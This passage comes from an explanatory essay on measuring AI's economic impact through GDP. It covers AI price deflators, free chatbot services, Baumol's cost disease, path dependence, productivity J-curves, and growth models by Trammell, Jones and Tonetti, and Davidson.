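| A token at GPT-4's science score (Epoch AI) | 40-fold | 80-fold |

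The larger estimates track the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard, whereas a deflator has to average over everything people buy, weighted by spending. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models but weights them equally, because public data on spending don't cover the whole period. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, the price fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and about 22-fold with more weight on more heavily used models. That sample comes from a single marketplace, so the size of the weighting effect is uncertain, but it suggests that a properly weighted deflator might fall much faster than 40% a year. An earlier OECD index, which uses assumed demand weights and includes other kinds of AI model, fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year.

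### Free services and unpaid work

A deflator cannot account for a free service, because there is no revenue to divide by a price index. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users but only 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service. Household consumption in the national accounts includes the subscribers' payments but nothing for free use. It also omits AI features in free products such as search engines.

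GDP can fall when a free service replaces a paid one. Suppose a household used to pay an accountant $300 to prepare its tax return and now does it with a free chatbot. Measured consumption falls by $300, although the household still gets its tax return. If the household spends the $300 on something else and the accountant finds other work, GDP recovers. But it no longer includes the tax return, which is now prepared at home without payment, like the home-cooked meal in Trammell's example.

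Public services have a related problem, because statisticians often value them by the cost of their inputs. If AI lets a benefits office process the same claims for $6 million instead of $10 million, the accounts could show a 40% fall in output.

GDP-B (the B stands for "benefits") is one proposal for counting free services. As Trammell explains, Brynjolfsson and colleagues periodically ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product, and use the answers to estimate what it is worth to them. Suppose each of the roughly 385 million ChatGPT users without a standard subscription would have wanted $10 a month to stop using it. The free service would have been worth about $46 billion a year, or 0.04% of world output at market exchange rates. At $100 a month, it would have been worth almost 0.4%.

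Such answers are hard to add up. People might want very little money to give up one chatbot while they can use a free rival, but a lot to give up all chatbots, so the total depends on how the survey groups the services. Adding the answers to ordinary GDP would also count free services at their full value to users, but goods such as bread only at their price. Trammell accepts that such surveys could in principle fill the gap left by new and free goods. However, they would measure prosperity perfectly only if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending the same way at every income. Since people don't, growth can stay slow even in a perfectly measured index.

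Coyle and Poquiz mention two other ways to value a free service. Statisticians could use the cost of providing it, which would understate the value of a service that is cheap to run and very useful. Or they could use the price of the paid version, which would probably overstate the free service's value to people who have chosen not to pay.

### The 2025 accounting rules and Coyle's proposals

According to Coyle and Poquiz, the 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for compiling GDP, classifies AI as a distinct type of software and recommends that countries record data as an asset. If a company pays its staff $10 million to assemble a dataset that it will use for several years, recording the dataset as an asset adds at least $10 million of investment to GDP, whereas it would have added nothing if recorded as a running cost.

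The revision recommends valuing data at its production costs, including labour, purchased inputs and wear on equipment, plus a mark-up for expected profit when the producer sells in a market. This is practical, but it misses the value a dataset can gain when AI models get better at using it. Cost is an even worse guide to the value of what AI produces. If a company generates a film or a computer program almost for free and earns money from it for years, valuing it at cost would add almost nothing to investment. Coyle and Poquiz also regard price deflators and depreciation for AI as unsolved.

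Changing the accounting rules raises the level of GDP, which could look like growth if a figure compiled under the old rules is compared with one compiled under the new rules. A growth threshold should therefore require the same rules for both years being compared.

Coyle discusses her wider criticism of GDP in Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle*, where she argues that a framework from the 1940s is increasingly inadequate for an economy of digital services and intangible assets. For AI, she and Poquiz recommend that statistical agencies collect:

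- the value and type of AI services that each firm buys
- what tasks workers do and how long they take, since AI can change a job without changing its title
- benchmark results and customer ratings, to adjust the prices of services for quality
- how long firms take to produce things, and how much time AI saves at home
- data on how people use AI products, through agreements with technology companies

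In *Review of “Making AI Count”*, Corrado (2025) adds that analysing AI requires statistics organised by business function. Most of these data would show where AI is changing work, and some would help establish whether AI caused a rise in growth. They could help judge whether a threshold had been met, but they couldn't replace GDP in its definition because they wouldn't produce a single growth rate.

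### How much the errors matter at 5% and at 30%

The effect of a wrong AI price on measured GDP depends on how much of final spending goes to AI:

understatement of growth = AI's share of final spending × ln(recorded price / correct price)

Each price here is relative to the previous year's, and the share is the average for the two years. If a statistical office uses matched models and records a 7% price fall when the correct figure is 40%, the logarithm is ln(0.93 / 0.60), or 0.44. If the price actually fell 13-fold, the logarithm is 2.5.

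On Korinek and McKelvey's figures, revenue from American AI services was about 0.5% of US GDP in 2025. Even if final users had bought all these services, this error would have lowered measured US growth by only 0.2 percentage points in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. The true error is probably smaller because businesses buy most AI services. As a share of world output, the revenue is only about a quarter as large.

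But AI's share of final spending could rise. The next table shows how large it would have to be for growth to cross a threshold without the same matched-model index showing it.

| Correct fall in AI's price in one year | Share at which growth of 5% appears as 3% | Share at which growth of 30% appears as 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.4% | 49% |
| 5-fold | 1.2% | 14% |
| 13-fold | 0.8% | 9% |

A threshold of 5% is thus within ordinary measurement error once AI accounts for a few per cent of final spending. The AI sector would have to be much larger for measurement error to hide growth of 30%. With prices falling so fast, the sector could keep its share of spending only if people used several times as much AI each year as the year before.

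Unrecorded improvements in the rest of the economy could matter more. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of medical diagnosis, which AI could improve without raising spending. If half of final spending went on services whose quality improved by 4% a year more than the accounts showed, growth of 5% would appear as 3%. Growth of 30% would appear as 5% only if unrecorded quality improvements in those services exceeded 50% a year. Free services could account for the same gap only if their value rose by about $32 trillion in one year, or $4,000 for every person alive.

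Most of these errors lower measured growth, as does leaving out what firms invest in reorganising themselves around AI. But a deflator that falls too fast would raise it. Suppose AI accounts for 10% of final spending and its true price falls by 40%, but the statistical office records a 13-fold fall because developers have trained their models to do well on benchmarks. World growth of 7% would then appear as 31%, above the 30% threshold. Once AI is a large part of the economy, even a definition with a high threshold has to specify how to deflate AI services. A cautious version would count the threshold as met only if growth exceeds 30% under both a slow-falling and a fast-falling price index for AI.

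## Why real GDP can stay slow when production speeds up

Even with perfect data, real GDP can grow slowly while production accelerates. When a good becomes abundant, people often spend a smaller share of their money on it, so the goods that are still scarce come to dominate chain-weighted real GDP.

This differs from the usual complaint that GDP misses the value of new goods. A commenter on John Wentworth's essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) imagines a pill that adds 30 healthy years to a person's life and sells for almost nothing from its first day. The pill would add very little to GDP, which might even fall as the healthcare industry shrank. A GDP-B survey could in principle measure the missing value, but it wouldn't change the result in the examples that follow.

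### Trammell's example with two goods

In February 2025, Trammell described an economy in which everyone has the preferences

utility = ln(x1) + x2

where x1 and x2 are the quantities of good 1 and good 2 that a person consumes. An extra unit of good 1 is worth 1/x1, so it is worth less the more people already have. An extra unit of good 2 is always worth 1.

At first only good 1 exists, and its output, x1, grows by 2% a year. In year 0, when x1 reaches 1, a breakthrough automates all existing production and makes good 2 possible. Good 2 starts at a price just high enough that nobody buys it, so the index doesn't leave out any benefit from its introduction.

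From year 0 to year 14, the two goods are equally easy to make, so they cost the same. Productivity in both grows by 30% a year compounded continuously, or 35% compounded yearly. A second unit of good 1 would be worth less than a unit of good 2, so people keep buying just one unit of good 1 and spend everything else on good 2. By year 14 the economy makes e^(0.3 × 14), or about 67, units in total, one of good 1 and 66 of good 2.

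After year 14, productivity in good 1 doubles every year while productivity in good 2 stops growing. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much and its price halves. People therefore spend the same amount on it as before, 1/67 of the total, and go on buying 66 units of good 2:

GDP growth = (1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) = 1.5%

This calculation uses the first year's prices. The Fisher index gives 1.1%. Either way, the economy grows more slowly than it did before the breakthrough. For GDP to grow by 30%, output of good 1 would have to grow by about 2,000% a year.

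If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would have grown at the same rate until year 14 and then doubled every year. The table compares the two economies, using the 1.5% figure.

| | Real GDP in year 14 (year 0 = 1) | Real GDP in year 24 | Utility in year 14 | Utility in year 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only good 1 | 67 | 68,000 | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Both goods | 67 | 77 | 66 | 73 |

By year 24, real GDP is almost 900 times as large in the economy without good 2 as in the economy with it, yet everyone would prefer to live in the economy with good 2.

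However, the example is a weaker objection to growth thresholds than it seems. With both goods, GDP grows by 35% a year for fourteen years before it slows, so the economy would meet the 30% threshold and the four-year doubling long before year 14. Showing that growth might never reach a threshold would require an example without the initial boom.

### Food, string quartets and free books

Trammell gave two such examples in August 2026. In one, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1% a year once there are more than a few. The enjoyment anyone can get from food or music in a day is limited, so food loses value as it becomes plentiful. Spending moves to string quartets, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

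How quickly this happens depends on how fast each good loses value as its quantity grows. Suppose an extra unit of a good becomes worth a quarter as much whenever the quantity doubles, so spending on that good halves relative to spending on the other. Starting from the year when people spend equal amounts on both, growth would slow as follows.

| Years later | Food's share of spending | GDP growth |
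|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 1.1% |

People have as much food as they would have had without the music, and they have the music too. Even so, real GDP eventually falls further and further behind what it would have been if nobody had invented string quartets. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, present a version in which workers make both goods, with the same result. (Jones is Charles Jones, who wrote *The Facts of Economic Growth*.)

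In Trammell's other example, every good eventually becomes free, yet GDP growth never rises. The model has an endless series of goods. Output of each one accelerates until it is unlimited, but by then its share of spending has fallen to zero. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can read the *Canterbury Tales* online for free, so people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

The model gives a constant growth rate of 400% per unit of time, and a unit can be any length. If a unit is 200 years, GDP grows by 2% a year, and goods at different stages look like this.

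| Years until the good is free | Growth of its output per year | Spending on it (good 100 years away = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4% | 1 |
| 20 | 2.2% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 0.02 |

Growth multiplied by spending is the same in every row, so each good contributes equally to GDP growth at every stage. The contributions always add up to 2%, no matter how many goods have already become free.

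Measured GDP can also grow at a steady rate when production is not growing exponentially. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2023) presents a model in which a constant number of new goods appear each year. Measured growth is stable, even though none of the quantity, quality or variety of goods grows exponentially.

### Path dependence

The level of a chain-weighted index depends on the path an economy took as well as on what it now produces, which economists call path dependence. The effect is easy to calculate with the preferences in Trammell (2025). Suppose an economy starts with one unit of good 1 and none of good 2, and ends with ten units of good 1 and nine of good 2.

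If good 1 grows first, it accounts for all spending, so its tenfold rise multiplies GDP by ten. The arrival of good 2 then multiplies GDP by ten again, for a total increase of 100-fold. If good 2 grows first, GDP also rises tenfold, but good 1 then accounts for only a tenth of spending. Its tenfold rise multiplies GDP by 10^0.1, or about 1.26, for a total increase of 12.6-fold. Both economies start and end with the same goods, but measured GDP grows about eight times as much in the first.

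An economy could even change along one route and return along the other, and end up producing exactly what it produced at the start but with real GDP 7.9 times as high.

Ordinary growth rates can also differ for this reason. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) describes three countries that start at the same point and finish at the same point, but whose measured growth ranges from 2% to 3.5% a year.

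Path dependence disappears if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that spending shares can change with prices but not with income. When their budgets double and prices stay the same, people with these preferences buy twice as much of everything.

Under these conditions there is a utility function U that doubles whenever every quantity doubles. People buy each good up to the point where its price reflects the value of one more unit, so a good's share of spending is

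share of good i = (extra utility from one more unit of good i × quantity of good i) / U

The growth rate of U equals the sum of each good's growth rate weighted by this share. Since U depends only on what people consume now, the order in which the goods grew does not affect it. Erdil and Besiroglu use preferences of this kind in one of their models, where GDP tracks utility perfectly.

Real GDP can still grow slowly when production speeds up, if the output of some goods grows slowly and people won't accept other goods in their place. But slow GDP growth would then mean that people were only slowly getting more of what they wanted.

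Real people don't have shared homothetic preferences. Trammell points out, for example, that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving. Without such preferences, there is no single correct growth rate that could be measured with a better price index. In a talk on *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell says people draw the wrong lesson when they notice that today's goods are far better than a large multiple of what an Italian could buy in 1500 and infer that official figures must overstate inflation.

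### Baumol's cost disease and Riedel's reply

Economists have long called a similar effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago, while factories have become much more productive. Performances therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people don't accept factory goods as a substitute for music, a growing share of spending goes to the slow-growing sector, and total growth slows.

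In debates about AI, Baumol's effect usually refers to existing goods that only people can provide. Tasks that hold up production itself are a separate problem. A common reply is that few goods depend entirely on human work, so AI would eventually speed up production of nearly everything. Trammell argues that this reply isn't enough, because even if machines can make every existing good, they may also make new goods possible, and output of those could grow slowly.

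Jess Riedel replied to Trammell that this is still essentially Baumol's effect. He removed both the invention and the automation from the example, and kept the preferences. In his version, good 2 is available from the beginning, but nobody wants it until good 1 is plentiful. Productivity grows at a steady rate r1 in good 1 and at a lower rate r2 in good 2. From the year people start buying good 2,

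GDP growth = r2 + (r1 − r2) × e^(−r2 × t)

where t is the number of years since then. With r1 at 10% and r2 at 1%, growth falls from 10% to 6.5% after 50 years and 4.3% after 100, and eventually approaches 1%. No technology changed its pace. Growth slowed because people had enough of good 1 to start wanting something else.

Riedel concludes that the slowdown comes from the utility function. Past technologies also gave people more of what they already had and led them to want other things. He sees little reason to expect productivity gains from AI to reveal stranger preferences than earlier gains did, so he thinks the past is a reasonable guide.

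Trammell accepted the description "basically Baumol" for the effect, but he disagreed about the past. He would expect GDP growth to rise a lot if AI only made today's economy run faster. But the technology that automates production might also change which goods people can invent, so the boom and the slowdown could have the same cause and arrive together. Growth of 30% a year would also soon make the economy thousands of times larger, and nobody knows what people would want at that level of wealth.

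Riedel then asked what product people could never make without full automation, even with unlimited time. The only one he could think of was a human painting of an otherwise fully automated economy. He also thought Trammell's result needed extreme assumptions, such as one good that loses value quickly and another that never does. Trammell answered with a model in which people value all goods in the same way and output of every good accelerates, but GDP grows at a constant rate. The free-books model has these features, so the result doesn't depend on treating two goods differently.

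Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, suggests that new goods have usually needed a lot of labour, and that the effect on GDP growth depends largely on whether AI's new goods will too. If machines can make them, he expects their output to grow quickly, which would prevent the slowdown in the two-good example. Trammell replies that GDP can grow slowly even when the output of every new good eventually grows fast.

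Riedel seems right about the mechanism, but his appeal to the past is less reassuring than it sounds. Output per person in the United States grew by about 2% a year through electrification, cars and computers. Trammell tentatively suggests that growth in the richest countries has been so steady partly because people keep moving on to new goods. If so, measured growth could stay slow after AI too. Trammell himself doesn't expect new goods to outweigh the direct effect of faster production, and says they could add to that effect if their output grew faster than average.

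### Fixed prices and fixed baskets

One obvious fix would be to value every year's output at the prices of a single year, so that a good wouldn't lose weight as it became cheaper. Wentworth favours something like this. He argues that GDP mostly measures growth in the goods that technology has revolutionised least, and that GDP at 1960 prices would better show how strange today's world would seem to someone from 1960.

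In his example, an economy makes three units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents and raises its output to 15 units, while apples stay the same. Total output triples when measured at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but grows only 1.36-fold at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50.

Wentworth expects GDP to look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate real GDP using prices from after the jump. But in 1996 the United States switched from single-year prices to chain weighting, as he acknowledges, and other rich countries also use it. The Fisher index for his example gives growth of 102%, so the breakthrough in brass would be very visible in GDP. Repeating the same changes in price and output would have less effect, with growth of 67% in the second round and 41% in the third.

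Fixed prices have a worse problem. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US growth in 1998 using prices from several different years.

| Prices used | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

If GDP were measured at 1970 prices, the United States would have passed a 30% growth threshold in 1998. Computing power was extremely expensive in 1970, so the computers people bought in 1998 would have been valued very highly. In his exchange with Trammell, Riedel makes the same point with transistors. He estimates that a year's production today would be worth a trillion trillion dollars at a 1949 price of about $1,000 each.

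Growth in a fixed-price index can also speed up when no industry's growth does. FRBSF Economic Letter's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) describes an economy where computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output stays constant. If the two start with equal value, total growth at the first year's prices begins at 5% and drifts towards 10%. Growth would pass an 8% threshold after about 15 years without any acceleration in technology.

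Trammell objects that abundance of a single good needn't matter much. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output measured at last year's prices would be enormous, but the only benefit would be free orange juice for people on the beach.

Riedel considered another fix, counting how many copies of today's basket of goods the economy could buy in each future year. This has the opposite fault, because the basket always includes the slowest-growing goods, which in the long run make up almost all of its cost. The table applies each method to Trammell's two-good economy over the ten years after year 14, during which output of good 1 rises 1,024-fold and output of good 2 stays the same.

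| Method | Output in year 24 (year 14 = 1) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chain weighting | 1.16 | 1.5% |
| Year 14 prices | 16.3 | 32% |
| Number of year 14 baskets | 1.015 | 0.15% |

A definition based on fixed prices would therefore count these years as transformative, while one based on the basket would show almost no growth. Neither result is more correct, because fixed prices give too much weight to a good that people hardly value any more, and the basket gives it almost none.

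Trammell and Jones propose giving up on total output and measuring wellbeing through the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. New and better goods make life more worth living, so people should pay more to avoid dying. Their formula is

growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of time preference − interest rate

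where the rate of time preference is how much less people value the future than the present. This avoids path dependence, but the results are very uncertain. The main estimate is that lifetime utility in the United States has risen more than fivefold since 1940. With an interest rate 4 percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, it would instead have fallen by more than half, as Trammell and Jones acknowledge. A preliminary version from March 2026 also has lifetime utility falling by 0.5% a year since 1980 in its main calculation. A threshold based on this measure would be much harder to apply than one based on GDP.

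### What a missed threshold would mean

Trammell gives a one-in-two chance that GDP growth peaks at no more than about ten times today's rate, which is roughly the 30% threshold. He sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human attention, permanently holds growth below that level. If nothing does, he still sees a one-in-four chance that growth peaks no higher, which adds one in six to the total. But if machines do automate everything, his central guess is that growth will be a million to ten million times faster than today. These are rough personal estimates, and they cover slow regulation and adoption as well as the effects of new goods.

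Erdil and Besiroglu are more optimistic about growth. They expect AI to increase GDP 1,000- to 10,000-fold, even if people insist on having humans do some tasks. At 30% a year, a 1,000-fold increase would take 26 years, so this preference could eventually stop a boom without preventing growth from reaching the threshold.

If world growth stayed at 5% despite very capable AI, that would be strong evidence that AI hadn't suddenly accelerated production of most things people were already buying. An acceleration across most of the economy would raise GDP growth until spending shares changed. For growth to stay at 5% while output of some goods doubled every year, those goods could make up no more than 5% of spending, even if nothing else grew.

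An observer could check for such a case by looking at individual industries. If AI had transformed production but people had shifted their spending to other things, output of many older goods would be rising rapidly while their prices and shares of spending fell sharply, whereas if AI had changed little, most output would be growing at its usual pace and spending shares would be fairly stable. National accounts already report spending, prices and quantities by category, so much of the evidence would be available.

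Erdil and Besiroglu note that AI could also pose a serious military threat or reshape the physical environment while human preferences kept world output from growing quickly.

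## Allowing for the delay between AI capability and measured growth

Even if AI could eventually push world growth past a threshold, published figures might not show it until years after the technology existed. Cotra's definition avoids the problem by counting the growth that AI could produce. A forecaster who wants to predict observed growth has to estimate the delay, which has five stages:

1. Developers turn a capability into a product that people can afford.
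2. Firms and households adopt the product.
3. Firms reorganise their work around it.
4. The reorganised work raises total output.
5. Statistical offices publish the increase.

The stages overlap. Firms start using early versions of a product while developers are still improving it, so adding up the lengths of the stages would overstate the total delay.

### From capability to adoption

The first stage can be very short for software, because the price of matching an older model's performance falls quickly. Machines that act in the physical world take longer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for them in 2005.

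Even a cheap AI product needs enough computers to run it. In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson says that AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year. It can readily automate the task only if there are also enough chips to replace everyone who does it. A forecast of AI that matches human professionals may refer to either performing or automating their tasks, and automation could come later.

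Adoption has been slow in manufacturing. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants and found that 22.8% used any AI in 2021. Weighting plants by how intensively they used AI gives a much lower figure. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how fast firms adopt language models. Most of the plants already used some digital technology, but that alone wasn't enough for them to adopt AI. The adopters tended to be large and to have newer systems such as cloud computing.

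AI can now do far more than firms use it for. Jones notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Yet Davidson estimates that automating even 1% of the world's cognitive tasks, meaning work that people could do remotely or that depends on the brain, would add about $0.5 trillion a year to GDP. Korinek and McKelvey put the revenue of American AI services at $164 billion in 2025, about a third of that amount. Revenue is only a rough guide, because customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it. But it would have to rise about 60-fold to reach the $10 trillion a year that Davidson associates with automating 20% of cognitive tasks.

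### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

Electricity shows why adoption alone may do little for output. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor could keep its old layout, but it gained little. The larger gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called this change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Rinehart says the transition was complete only in the 1940s, some 60 years after Thomas Edison's early work on electric lighting. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

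Reorganising also takes time and money, which firms spend on new procedures, training and data. Statisticians count this effort as an input, but much of what it produces is intangible and never recorded as investment, so measured productivity dips at first. Later these intangible assets raise output, and measured productivity rises too much because the accounts don't include them among the inputs. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

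Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. For three years, five of them design new procedures, so measured output falls to 95. In the fourth year everyone returns to production, and the new procedures raise output to 110. Measured growth that year is 15.8%, although output is only 10% above its original level. If the accounts had valued the new procedures at 5 units a year, measured growth would have been zero for three years and then 10%. Unmeasured investment can hide a transformation at first and exaggerate it later. Comparing output with its earlier peak, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, removes the exaggeration in this example but not the initial delay.

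The best evidence for a J-curve in individual businesses comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which linked surveys of American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021 to nearly a decade of performance data. At first, plants' total factor productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation increase in AI use. A second method, meant to isolate the causal effect, gave a loss of about 44%, but only for businesses on the margin of adopting AI. McElheran and colleagues warn that digitally advanced firms would probably do better.

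They attribute the dip to real disruption as well as to investment that the accounts don't record. Plants held more half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. At older plants, abandoning management practices that had previously worked explains about half of the productivity loss. Early adopters that survived then grew faster. Among younger plants, each standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. The study therefore supports a pattern of a dip followed by faster growth, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how long it took for the average plant's gains to exceed its losses, because the data don't record the year of adoption and end in 2022.

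Better AI could also bring sudden gains once it can do several connected steps of a job. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps and call an unbroken run of steps done by AI a "chain". Suppose a job has five one-hour steps, and a person needs half an hour to check each chain. If AI can do every step except the third, the person spends two hours on the job, one doing the third step and one checking the two chains. When AI learns the third step, one chain covers the whole job and the person spends only half an hour, so automating a one-hour step saves an hour and a half.

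### Weak links

Firms can reorganise successfully and still raise total output only a little, because some tasks are weak links, which other tasks can't easily replace. The slowest of these limit the total. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When s is below 1, output stays finite even if some tasks become free. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine tasks with a formula that becomes simple when s is 0.5 and all tasks have equal weight:

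1 / output = average of (1 / quantity of each task)

Suppose the quantity of every task is 1, so output is also 1. AI then makes half the tasks free, so firms can have as much of them as they want. Those tasks now add nothing to the average, which falls to 0.5, and output rises to 2. If the people who did the free tasks move to the remaining ones and are equally good at them, the quantity of each remaining task doubles. The average then falls to 0.25, and output rises to 4.

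For any share b of tasks that becomes free,

output if workers stay idle = (1 − b)^(−s/(1 − s))

output if workers move = (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − s))

The table gives total output relative to a starting level of 1 and, in brackets, the average yearly growth if the change takes 20 years.

| Share of tasks that becomes free | Elasticity | Workers stay idle | Workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 (3.5%) | 4 (7.2%) |
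| 90% | 0.5 | 10 (12.2%) | 100 (25.9%) |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.3 (1.5%) | 2.7 (5.1%) |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 (5.1%) | 27 (17.9%) |

Average growth reaches Cotra's range of 20–30% in only one of these cases. In that case, if firms automated the same number of tasks every year, output would grow by about 10% in the first year and 110% in the last, because automating each further task raises output more as fewer remain.

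Jones and Tonetti use the version in which nobody moves to estimate how perfect automation would affect today's economy. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5. If cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP, automating all of it would raise GDP by 50% with the same elasticity, or by a little under 20% with an elasticity of 0.3. A 50% gain spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth during that decade only.

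These results depend heavily on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.75, automating the same cognitive work would more than triple GDP. Jones and Tonetti defend a low value partly by pointing to computers. Computing power has grown about 100 million-fold since the early 1970s, but information technology still accounts for only a few per cent of value added because its price fell so fast. This is good evidence that weak links limited the gains from computing, but an AI system that could do most human tasks would remove many of those links.

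### How slowly growth accelerates in Jones and Tonetti's model

The calculations above leave out research. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Automation therefore speeds itself up, but weak links slow its effect on output.

To set the pace, they needed to know how quickly automation had happened in the past, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time. They rightly call this step "heroic". They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but this falls to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported.

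They simulate two futures. If AI continues the past pattern of automation, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is only a sign that the model has broken down, but growth must pass 30% before that point.

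Jones's slides from May 2026 contain slightly faster simulations. In the second future, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes the model. That simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%, which the American economy has not sustained. A safer reading is that growth reaches 13% 20 years after a break from past growth, which would be around 2046 if the break began in 2026.

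The distant future in the model is much less certain than the next few decades. It depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

In January 2026 slides, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.40 for the economy as a whole. By March they had lowered the elasticity to 0.3 and revised other numbers, which brought Φ down to 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, that gives long-run growth of 19%, just short of Cotra's threshold. A Φ of 0.97 would give 32%. Yet the forecast for 2060 hardly changed, with income 19% above trend in January and 13% above it in March. The model therefore isn't a reliable guide to whether growth will ever reach 30%, but its prediction of slow change over the next few decades, if past patterns continue, is fairly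 stable.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a journal article by Jones, and adds that land, natural resources and slow political change could also hold back growth. In Jones's article, replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by only 19%, although cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives this figure when the elasticity of substitution is 0.2.

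### The case for a short delay

Jones and Tonetti estimate the pace of automation from decades in which machines could do only particular tasks. In his takeoff model, Davidson starts from AI development and asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

The model measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation used to train an AI system with the quality of its algorithms:

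effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that automating all cognitive tasks requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years. But AI would also help improve software and chips and raise the output that pays for them. With these effects and his best guesses for the other inputs, the full model gives about five years. When he varies the inputs to reflect his uncertainty, the median is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

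The model ignores delays in deploying AI, so its forecast is of what AI could do. Weak links can also keep growth below the 30% threshold, even if deployment is immediate. Suppose cognitive tasks are half of all tasks, and AI's share of them rises from 20% to 100% in three years. Output grows by about 48% a year if the elasticity is 0.5 and workers move to physical tasks, but by about 9% if the elasticity is 0.3 and workers stay idle.

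Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out several ways AI could speed up growth. In their model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the worst bottlenecks. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else. Coey suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers could grow with investment, to make up for slow-growing human labour. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

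Digital workers could also shorten the time firms need to adopt AI and reorganise around it. If an AI agent can take over a remote worker's job using the same email and software, a firm has little to redesign. Agents could write the software that connects old systems, draft new procedures and train the remaining staff. They could do much less about a licensing law, a union contract or the time it takes to build a power station.

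Radiology shows why it is risky to assume that AI will replace whole jobs quickly. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their work. But this may only show what happens while AI can do some of a job's tasks. Jones expects wages to fall in jobs where AI can do all of them, such as driving for Uber.

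Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around the end of this decade. Human labour would then no longer be the weak link, and things like energy would limit growth instead. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about when machines can do physical work. The post cites a graph from the research group METR, which shows rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because the graph doesn't measure whether a robot can rewire a house or care for a patient with dementia.

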